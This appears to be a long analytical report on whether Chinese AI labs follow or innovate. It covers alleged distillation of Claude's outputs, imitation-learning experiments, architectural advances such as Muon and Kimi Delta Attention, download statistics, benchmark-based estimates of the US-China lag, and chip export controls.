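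The exchanges look much more important when compared with the data used in post-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and 01.AI made Yi's chat model with fewer than 10,000. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times R1's total, while DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of it, and some of those were grades or replies to political questions.

DeepSeek's September figure is more significant. That month, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash and credited much of its post-training progress to better data. That data could have included Claude's outputs, but it could also have included much else, and neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic has published enough to tell.

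The raw counts can also overstate or understate how much a lab gained. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, which adds no new examples. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help build its training environments, and a few thousand exchanges used for that might help more than millions of ordinary answers.

### What experiments have found

Outsiders can't easily measure how much a particular campaign improved a model, as Just Security acknowledges, because the gain depends on the skill involved and what the lab does with the data. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it gives no figures. Published experiments on smaller models are more informative.

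An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the fine-tuned models were about as good as ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy, and the paper concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

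By 2025 the base models were better and teacher models could supply long reasoning. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues picked 1,000 difficult, varied and well-written questions from a set of 59,000. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on a reasoning model's solutions to those questions, and its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 27% to 50%. Choosing the examples well mattered far more than having a lot of them. Training on 1,000 questions chosen at random gave a score of only 37%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53%, which is one more correct answer on the 30-problem exam than the selected 1,000 gave.

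DeepSeek ran the most useful comparison by training the same Alibaba model in two ways. The model scored 47.0% on AIME with reinforcement learning and 72.6% when fine-tuned instead on 800,000 examples from R1, which itself scored 79.8%. Fine-tuning brought the model close to R1's score, though not past it, and took far less computation than reinforcement learning.

Both successful experiments involved mathematics and a student model much smaller than frontier models. A leading lab has a stronger base model and can do its own reinforcement learning, so a teacher model should help it less. R1-Zero, for example, did well on AIME without being trained on worked solutions.

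Distillation may help more with agents than with mathematical reasoning. A program can check a mathematical answer instantly, but training an agent by reinforcement learning requires building realistic software for it to work in and deciding what counts as success. Training it on a capable model's records of whole tasks takes less work. The campaigns Anthropic describes fit this explanation, since they concentrated on programming, tool use and long tasks. Distillation was therefore probably worth more to Chinese labs in 2026, when they were competing to build agents, than it had been to DeepSeek when it built R1.

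### ByteDance's ban

A large Chinese lab that did not distil its rivals' models would make a useful comparison, and ByteDance may be one. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the practice in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to the American news site The Information. ByteDance is not among the companies Anthropic accused or the six that the US agencies named.

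Before the ban, ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's models while developing its own, according to internal documents that The Verge reported on in December 2023. ByteDance said it had used the models' outputs early in the project and removed them from its training data around the middle of that year. Anything it gained from those early models would have mattered little by 2026.

ByteDance has built strong models since then. In April 2025, three months after R1, it reported that its Seed1.5-Thinking model scored 86.7% on the same AIME exam, seven points above R1. Its Seedance models are also among the leading video models. But Stan writes that several smaller Chinese labs on Anthropic's list have since surpassed ByteDance's models.

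That is what one would expect if distillation gave the smaller labs a real advantage, especially as ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot or MiniMax. But ByteDance could also have fallen behind because it put more effort into consumer apps and video, or because its rivals had better ideas. Nobody outside the company knows how strictly it enforced the ban. Evidence from one company isn't enough to separate these explanations. But ByteDance's record makes it hard to believe that a Chinese lab needed distillation to build a competitive model, since by all accounts it remained one of the country's leading developers.

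### Could Google's models have been the teachers?

In the Google-and-Meta baseline, Chinese labs could not have trained on outputs from ChatGPT or Claude, but they could have used Gemini's. The *s1* experiment shows that Gemini's outputs could serve this purpose, because the 1,000 solutions came from Google's reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. At the time, it was arguably a more useful source of training data than o1, since Google let users read its reasoning.

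Others have evidently come to the same view of Gemini. According to Computer Weekly, Google reported in February 2026 that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Labs also seem to switch easily between the models they train on. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. After failing with Fable, Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

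Chinese labs could also have learned from Meta's Llama models. From July 2024 Meta allowed developers to use Llama's outputs to improve other models. Because Meta also published the weights, a lab could train on the probabilities Llama assigned to each possible next token, as well as on its answers. But DeepSeek's V3 had largely overtaken Llama by the end of that year, so training on Llama's outputs would have done little to improve it. From January 2025 Chinese labs could also train on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, whose licence permits distillation.

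The largest loss would have been training data from Claude on writing software and carrying out long tasks. The scale of the campaigns suggests that Chinese labs valued this data highly, but Anthropic can count only requests to Claude, so the labs may have used Gemini just as heavily. Without Claude, they would probably have trained their agents in 2026 on outputs from a somewhat weaker model and had to build more of their own training tasks. For mathematics and general reasoning, outputs from Gemini and R1 could have replaced most of what the safety-motivated labs' models provided, if Google had still released Gemini's reasoning models at about the same time without competition from OpenAI.

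## Do Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese labs also innovate?

A lab can copy some of another model's behaviour by training on that model's answers, but the answers contain almost no information about how the developer designed or trained it. Chinese labs had to work this out themselves or read about it, so their designs and training methods are a good place to look for original ideas. DeepSeek had several, but if no other Chinese lab did, the credit would belong to DeepSeek's founder and his hedge fund, and the follower hypothesis could still be true of the other labs.

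### How Qwen moved away from Llama

Alibaba's first Qwen models followed Llama closely. Alibaba then changed the design a little with each version and trained on far more text.

| Version | Released | Largest open-weight model | Training tokens | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2023 | 72 billion parameters | 3 trillion | Small changes to Llama's design |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 72 billion | 7 trillion | Grouped-query attention; a mixture-of-experts version |
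| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | GRPO in post-training |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 36 trillion | Mixture-of-experts flagship; optional reasoning |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion active) | Unknown | Linear attention in most layers |
| Qwen4 | November 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion active) | Unknown | Closed flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters |

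Alibaba's training data grew twelvefold in less than two years, to more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Alibaba expanded it by using one of its models to extract text from PDFs and others to write new mathematics and code.

In its reports, Alibaba credits other labs with many of the design changes. Grouped-query attention came from Google, as did a way to stop queries and keys from growing too large. The use of many small experts and the training method GRPO came from DeepSeek.

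One of Alibaba's own contributions is a small change to attention that it published in May 2025. After an attention head has gathered information from earlier tokens, the model multiplies the result by a gate:

output = attention result × σ(Wx),

where x represents the current token, W is a matrix that the model learns, and σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so without a gate many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is. With a gate near 0, a head can contribute nothing. Alibaba compared about 30 variants on models with up to 15 billion parameters, and the best gained about two points on MMLU's exam questions.

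DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold had used a similar gate in 2021, so Alibaba mainly showed where the gate helps in a language model, and why. Models from Moonshot and Meta now use gated attention too, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka.

Alibaba also found a way to train its smaller reasoning models with less computation. In on-policy distillation, the smaller model writes its own answers and a larger model grades every token, so the smaller model gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that started at 55.0% on the AIME mathematics exam reached 67.6% after 17,920 chip hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% when it was given 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation instead. Google DeepMind researchers had described the method in 2023, but Alibaba's results made it popular. The American start-up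 Thinking Machines built on them in October 2025.

Alibaba has not released the weights of all its models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the new flagship with earlier ones, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed. Alibaba released a small Qwen4 model in December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

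### Moonshot and the Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Nearly every large language model before 2025 used AdamW or its predecessor, Adam, which adjust each parameter separately. In late 2024 Keller Jordan and others published Muon, which treats each matrix of parameters as a unit. A typical update to a matrix is strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong, so the model also learns from the weak ones. If M is the running average of recent updates, then

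M = UΣVᵀ, and Muon uses UVᵀ,

where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds their strengths. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become about 1. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

Jordan's group tested Muon on small models. According to PyTorch, it trained them 35% faster than AdamW in one set of speed trials. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, describe how Moonshot adapted it for larger ones. They found that Muon's advantage shrank in longer runs because some parameters grew too large, so they borrowed AdamW's remedy of shrinking every parameter slightly at each step. They also found that Muon made smaller changes to larger matrices. A matrix whose longer side is 8,192 would get changes a quarter the size of those for one whose longer side is 512. Their corrected rule is

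new W = W − η(0.2 × √(longer side) × UVᵀ + λW),

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the shrinkage. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers were working on similar fixes at the same time.

A separate test, *Muon* (2025), found nearly the same saving, but Stanford researchers who tuned AdamW more carefully did not. They found that optimisers like Muon had an advantage of 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Moonshot has not also trained its largest models with AdamW for comparison, so the saving at that scale is uncertain.

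Moonshot ran into another problem while preparing to train Kimi K2, which has just over 1 trillion parameters. In a trial run, the scores that attention heads gave to pairs of tokens rose above 1,000, which can ruin training. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a fix called QK-Clip. Whenever a head's highest score passes 100, the optimiser shrinks the matrices that produce that head's queries and keys. If the score is 400, it halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

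Moonshot was the first to show publicly that Muon works on a very large model, though it did not invent Muon. OpenAI may have scaled it up privately, since Jordan had joined the company by the time Moonshot published. Other developers soon used Muon too. PyTorch lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. *MeqMuon* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 uses Moonshot's way of scaling the updates, with a constant of 0.18 instead of 0.2. In the United States, Nvidia added Muon to its Megatron software and tested it on K2's design, and the start-up Arcee trained Trinity Large with it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites both Jordan and Moonshot.

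### MiniMax, Moonshot and linear attention

DeepSeek shrank the KV cache, but the cache still grows with every token. Linear attention instead gives each head a fixed-size memory. Swiss researchers proposed it for transformers in 2020. It usually made models worse, because a small memory cannot hold every detail of a long text.

MiniMax was the first Chinese lab to use linear attention in a flagship model. Its MiniMax-01, released in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, used it in seven of every eight layers. Chinese researchers, some of them at Shanghai AI Laboratory, had developed the version MiniMax used. MiniMax estimated that M1, the reasoning model it built on this design, needed a quarter of the computation of DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens. A related idea had already worked at this scale in a 398-billion-parameter model that the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in August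 2024, which used another kind of fixed-size memory in the same proportion of layers.

MiniMax then returned to full attention in its M2 model of October 2025, because it had found that linear attention did well on simple tests but hurt complex reasoning in larger models. That same week, however, Moonshot published *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which described its model as the first with linear attention to beat full attention in a fair comparison.

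Their method, Kimi Delta Attention, is the latest of several improvements. In the simplest linear attention, a head's memory is a matrix S. For each token the model adds the product of the key k and the value v:

new S = S + kvᵀ.

To read the memory, it multiplies S by a query. But S only accumulates, so old entries blur new ones. A 2021 design from Switzerland therefore looks up what S already holds for a key and writes only the difference. In 2024, researchers from MIT and Nvidia added a forgetting rate and called the result Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba used their design in Qwen3.5. It has one forgetting rate for each head, while Moonshot gave each of a head's key channels its own:

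S′ = Diag(α) S,
new S = S′ + βk(v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ.

Here α holds the forgetting rates and β controls how strongly the model writes to memory. A head can now discard some kinds of information quickly and keep others for a long time. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer points out that each head's memory is a single 128 × 128 matrix. That is no more than an ordinary head of the same width stores for 64 tokens.

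Moonshot kept DeepSeek's latent attention in a quarter of the layers so that the model could still look up exact details. In a 48-billion-parameter test model, this mixture beat latent attention alone given the same training. It also cut the cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast after a million tokens.

Moonshot scaled this design up nearly 60-fold for Kimi K3, which uses it in 69 of 93 layers. K3 also drops RoPE, because a memory that changes with each token already depends on word order. RoPE's inventor, Su Jianlin, works at Moonshot and co-wrote the paper.

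K3's other main change, like DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections, concerns how layers share their results. With attention residuals, each layer receives a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs instead of a plain total. As *Depth Memory* (2026) explains the method, layer l receives

input = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(q · normalised vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the output of earlier layer i and q is a query that the layer learns in training. Each layer can therefore draw on whichever earlier results suit the current token. Swiss researchers had tried learned weights in 2024, but theirs were the same for every token. Raschka reports a small, consistent improvement for about 4% more training cost.

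In its Kimi announcement, Moonshot estimated that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computation as K2. The estimate covers the combined effect of the two new designs, better data, a better training recipe and a new expert layer, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. Raschka considers the expert layer essentially the same as one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleged, it could not have gotten any of these designs from them.

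Researchers elsewhere have begun to build on Moonshot's work. *Complex KDA* (2026), a European project, extends Kimi Delta Attention, which is Moonshot's refinement of Gated DeltaNet, a method Nvidia had helped to develop. *Gated DeltaNet-2*, by Choi at Nvidia, refines Moonshot's version by letting a model control separately how much it erases and how much it writes. It gets better results than Moonshot's version in models with 1.3 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses attention residuals.

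### Following DeepSeek inside China

Moonshot is also the clearest example of one Chinese lab following another. FriendliAI's *Moonlight 16B A3B* says the model from Moonshot's Muon experiments has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. *Kimi K2* describes K2's design as similar to DeepSeek-V3's and lists the differences.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
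| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts (chosen per token) | 256 (8) | 384 (8) |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot ran its own experiments before making these changes. It found that a model with eight times as many experts as it uses for each token needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same error as a model with 48 times as many. Doubling the attention heads reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would have increased the computation needed to run K2 on long texts by 83%. By the usual formula, training K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than V3 took.

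At least three other Chinese developers have used latent attention: Zhipu, Meituan and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. One attraction is that popular software for running models already supports DeepSeek's design. Alibaba and MiniMax preferred Google's grouped-query attention, and StepFun designed its own alternative. The use of many small experts has spread further than latent attention.

Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses both latent attention and DeepSeek's sparse attention. In Zhipu's tests, latent attention trained with Muon did worse than grouped-query attention. Zhipu closed the gap by applying Muon separately to each attention head's part of a matrix. Five months after GLM-5, K3 used what looks like the same idea under the name Per-Head Muon.

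By November 2026, Chinese labs' network designs had become hard to tell apart. The labs are still followers, but in network design they now often follow each other. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro replaced K3's latent attention layers with ones that use DeepSeek's sparse attention. According to Raschka, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's latent attention, sparse attention and constrained hyper-connections.

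### American use of Chinese models

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor did not mention that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until a developer noticed Kimi's name in the software. It then admitted the omission and said that about three-quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 was its own. The episode resembled the dispute over 01.AI's Yi, except that Cursor had reused the weights as well as the design.

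Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and grouped them by the country where their developers are headquartered. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Lambert and Brand also found that, among new models labeled as adaptations of another model, the share based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

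Downloads are a crude measure of use. An automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that serves millions of customers from a single download counts only once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the total, which favours Qwen. Lambert also campaigns for more investment in American open models, so he has a reason to stress China's lead. But the report includes figures that point the other way. Six months after its release, OpenAI's larger open-weight model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size at the same age.

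*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. It used trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned models, leaving 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used them. Papers that used a single family of models best show what researchers choose when they are not comparing models. Among these, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Qwen's share reached 22% in 2026, and Llama's was 9%. Among papers that used several families, 62% used Qwen and 65% used GPT.

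Much of Qwen's growth came from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that a 2026 paper from a Chinese institution had a 37% chance of relying on a Chinese open model, compared with 9% for a paper with no visible link to China. The gap is uncertain because he could find an institution's country for only 40% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers refer to Chinese open models at similar rates. Both findings can hold because a researcher may test Qwen alongside other models but still choose GPT for a project that needs only one. Jin and colleagues also found almost no references to Chinese models in American patents, perhaps because companies' lawyers prefer not to name them.

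Popularity gives Chinese designs influence, although, as with Llama, it does not make a model original. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes models, unrelated to Kimi despite the name, that take their depth and width from Qwen3 and their small experts from DeepSeek. Qwen had once taken its own depth and width from Llama in much the same way.

### What kinds of novelty have Chinese labs shown?

Chinese labs are strongest at making an idea work at a scale nobody had publicly attempted, as Moonshot did with Muon and then with Kimi Delta Attention. This is harder than it may look, because a method that succeeds in a small model often fails in a large one, as MiniMax found. The labs have also shown plenty of engineering skill. Moonshot, for example, trained K2 without a jump in error.

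New methods are rarer, and most of them modify something from abroad. Kimi Delta Attention adds one important change to a design from MIT and Nvidia. MiniMax's CISPO, a reinforcement learning method, is a similar case. MiniMax noticed that the clipping in PPO and GRPO often excluded rare but important words such as "however", which a model uses when it begins to reconsider. CISPO limits the influence of these words instead of ignoring them, and in MiniMax's tests it needed half as many training steps as a method from ByteDance and Tsinghua. Meta researchers later compared several such methods in a large study and chose CISPO for their recommended recipe.

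None of these labs has opened up a new research problem as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and o1. Efficient attention, sparse experts and better optimisers were already established research topics. American companies have adopted Chinese solutions in these areas, but they had already identified the problems themselves.

American developers most plausibly followed Chinese labs in a commercial strategy, releasing open models, rather than in a technical direction. Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and that August it began releasing them again. Lambert started his campaign the same month in response to a wave of Chinese releases, and the US Department of Energy has since begun its own open-model programme. Chinese labs did not invent this strategy, which Meta had already pursued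 with Llama, but their success gave American developers a new reason to adopt it.

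## How far behind are Chinese models, and why?

Chinese labs have produced new designs, but none of their models has yet clearly led the world. Kimi K3 came close in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Yet a broader set of tests put K3 about five months behind. The size of the lag depends heavily on what people measure.

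### How to measure a lag

A backward-looking lag is the time since American models first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. A forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Most published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast. The two lags can differ widely. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of about five months for K3, but projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its release.

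Both kinds of lag need a common scale. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that

score on a benchmark = σ(s × (C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

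The formula also shows why a gap in percentage points doesn't convert directly into months. On the same benchmark, going from 94% to 97% takes six times as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 53%. The time needed for a given gain in ability also varies. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one, so the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

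### What distorts the figures

Developers tune their models for well-known benchmarks, but this may not favour either country. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, analysed 447 models and found that labs' own scores averaged 5 points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs. The choice of benchmark mattered more, since the measured gap varied almost fivefold across metrics.

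When Moonshot launched K3, for example, it published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agents and none tested cybersecurity or very long texts. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35. But Moonshot left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Unreleased models make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. American labs also test their models more thoroughly for safety, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the real lag.

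Benchmark scores also leave out speed and cost. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, Taboga (2026) notes that K3 wrote about 130 million tokens to complete the tests of the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, twice the median for other models, and was the slowest of the six models he compared. A user who needs an answer quickly would find K3 further behind than its score suggests.

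### What the measurements show

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which compared American and Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported percentage gaps published by Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily, which is state-run, also cites Stanford University's AI Index.

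| Period | Measured by | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Best models, on its index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, on its index | 4 months on average |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Best models | 2.7% |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and US models, on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
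| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models | 6% |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | About 1.5 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's index | About 5 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models | About 3% |

Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch's 2026 figure is only an indirect update, because it compares open models with closed ones. The best open models have mostly been Chinese, but Chinese labs also keep some strong models closed.

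The percentages are the least informative measure of the gap. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7%, but Bloomberg's was still 9% in May, so the two clearly measured different things. Bloomberg's figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. It appears to come from LiveBench, a set of tests whose questions are regularly replaced, so tuning may affect it less than it affects older benchmarks.

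CAISI's estimate deserves more weight, since two of its nine benchmarks used questions that developers couldn't have trained on. In 2025, CAISI also found that earlier DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking were behind the American frontier, and CAISI (2026) found the same for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. CAISI isn't neutral, because it has a mandate to support American leadership in AI, but its estimate of eight months is close to Epoch's average.

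K3 narrowed the lag in some areas more than in others. When it came out, Artificial Analysis scored it at 57 on an index that gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming tasks. That placed it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test of offensive hacking. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of K3's hacking ability rested on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. By November, Artificial Analysis had scored Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, but the company revises its tests, so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

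Estimates from people in the Chinese industry vary about as much as the measurements do. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two or three years before DeepSeek to two or three months. Liang Wenfeng put it at six to 18 months (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Epoch's data, in which the lag has never exceeded 14 months since 2023, do not support Zhang's figure of two or three years for that period.

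Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, was more pessimistic. In January 2026 he warned that the gap might be "actually widening". Scores on Epoch's index from the previous months support him. Alibaba's July 2025 reasoning model scored 145.3, and Alibaba's September model, Moonshot's November model and DeepSeek's December model all scored between 144.6 and 145.3. Meanwhile, the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The uncertainty is a few points either way, but Chinese models were evidently making little progress on this index.

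K3 later reversed some of this. In the second half of 2026, Chinese models probably trail the American frontier by about four to eight months on broad tests, by less in building websites, and by more in hard mathematics and hacking.

### Chips and export controls

The US government has tried since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. It has changed the rules repeatedly, often in response to products that Nvidia designed to comply with them.

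| Date | US rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the restrictions to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15% of the H100's computing speed |
| December 2024 | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Chinese companies find it harder to make their own chips |
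| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Washington relents in July |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200 | Beijing at first discourages purchases |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for large clusters of US chips that Chinese companies use abroad | Chinese labs begin to lose rented computing power |

The early rules had less effect than their dates suggest. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which were legal to export for a year. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips, smuggled some and rented others in overseas data centres. The November 2026 rule was meant to stop the renting. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that the rule covers clusters equivalent to at least about 750 H100s, and that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

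Huawei can't yet fill the gap. In June 2025 a senior US export official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private analysts' estimates were several times higher. Huawei's 910C chip has about four-fifths of the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 on paper, and Nvidia has since released much faster chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

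The gap between companies is similarly wide. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, so a shortage of chips limits how many ideas a lab can test as well as how large a model it can train. It also limits how many customers the lab can serve. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it could not meet demand.

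### How much lag should the chip shortage cause?

A rough calculation helps here. Suppose that frontier labs use four times as much training compute each year, which is close to the trend in recent years. Suppose also that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given ability fourfold each year, as Dario Amodei estimated. Their effective compute then grows 16-fold a year. If a Chinese lab improves at the same rate but has only 1/r of the effective compute, it trails by

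lag in months = 12 × log r / log 16.

A tenfold shortage gives a lag of ten months. Epoch measured an average lag of seven months, which corresponds to only about a fivefold shortage.

Liang estimated in 2024 that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute for the same result. That inefficiency alone would cause a six-month lag. Combined with a tenfold shortage of chips, it would cause a 16-month lag, longer than any Epoch has measured since 2023.

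The growth rates are uncertain, but they would have to be very different to change the result. The chip shortage is large enough to explain more than the whole lag, so Chinese labs must be making up some of the difference. DeepSeek's efficient designs probably help, and analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) doubt that distillation is the only explanation. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek or Kimi K2 used compute more efficiently than American models. American labs can also copy efficient designs once Chinese labs publish them. Chinese labs benefit from seeing what already works, which is much harder for American labs because nobody is ahead of them.

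### Two readings of a steady lag

Chinese models have stayed within months of the American frontier through several changes in models and export rules. Under the follower hypothesis, they lag because Chinese developers wait for American demonstrations. The innovator hypothesis is that the developers are short of chips, which leads to different predictions.

| | If Chinese labs wait to be shown | If they only lack chips |
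|---|---|---|
| Chips become plentiful | The lag shrinks to the time needed to copy and train a model, perhaps three months | The lag disappears, and Chinese labs sometimes lead |
| The American frontier pauses | Chinese models catch up, then slow sharply | Chinese models catch up and overtake at nearly the same pace |

Chips became even scarcer in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu had planned to release its 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November but might have to wait until 2027, partly because of the new chip rule. Tencent also said its next model would be late, and an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs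 tighten* (2026) blamed the chip controls.

These delays show that chips limit Chinese labs, but a lab needs chips to copy a model as well as to invent one. The most widely reported forecast from that month is even less helpful, because it concerns distillation rather than chips. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that if they lost all access to distillation, their lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months.

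More chips would help Chinese labs but would not by themselves put them in front. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 100 times as much training compute as Alibaba's reasoning model of the same month. Grok 4 scored only two points higher on Epoch's index. A year later, scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese labs on Artificial Analysis's index, although Google has far more chips than any of them. ByteDance is richer than Moonshot but has not stayed ahead of it.

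Events in 2024 and 2025 support both readings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the frontier began to advance almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Chinese labs kept up with the faster pace without a comparable increase in chips, which makes sense if they learned from American labs which approaches to try. But by December 2025 they still had not matched GPT-5, even though OpenAI had shown what was possible by releasing it in August. GPT-5 probably took over 15 times as much compute as Moonshot's best model of that autumn, so a lack of chips is the more likely reason.

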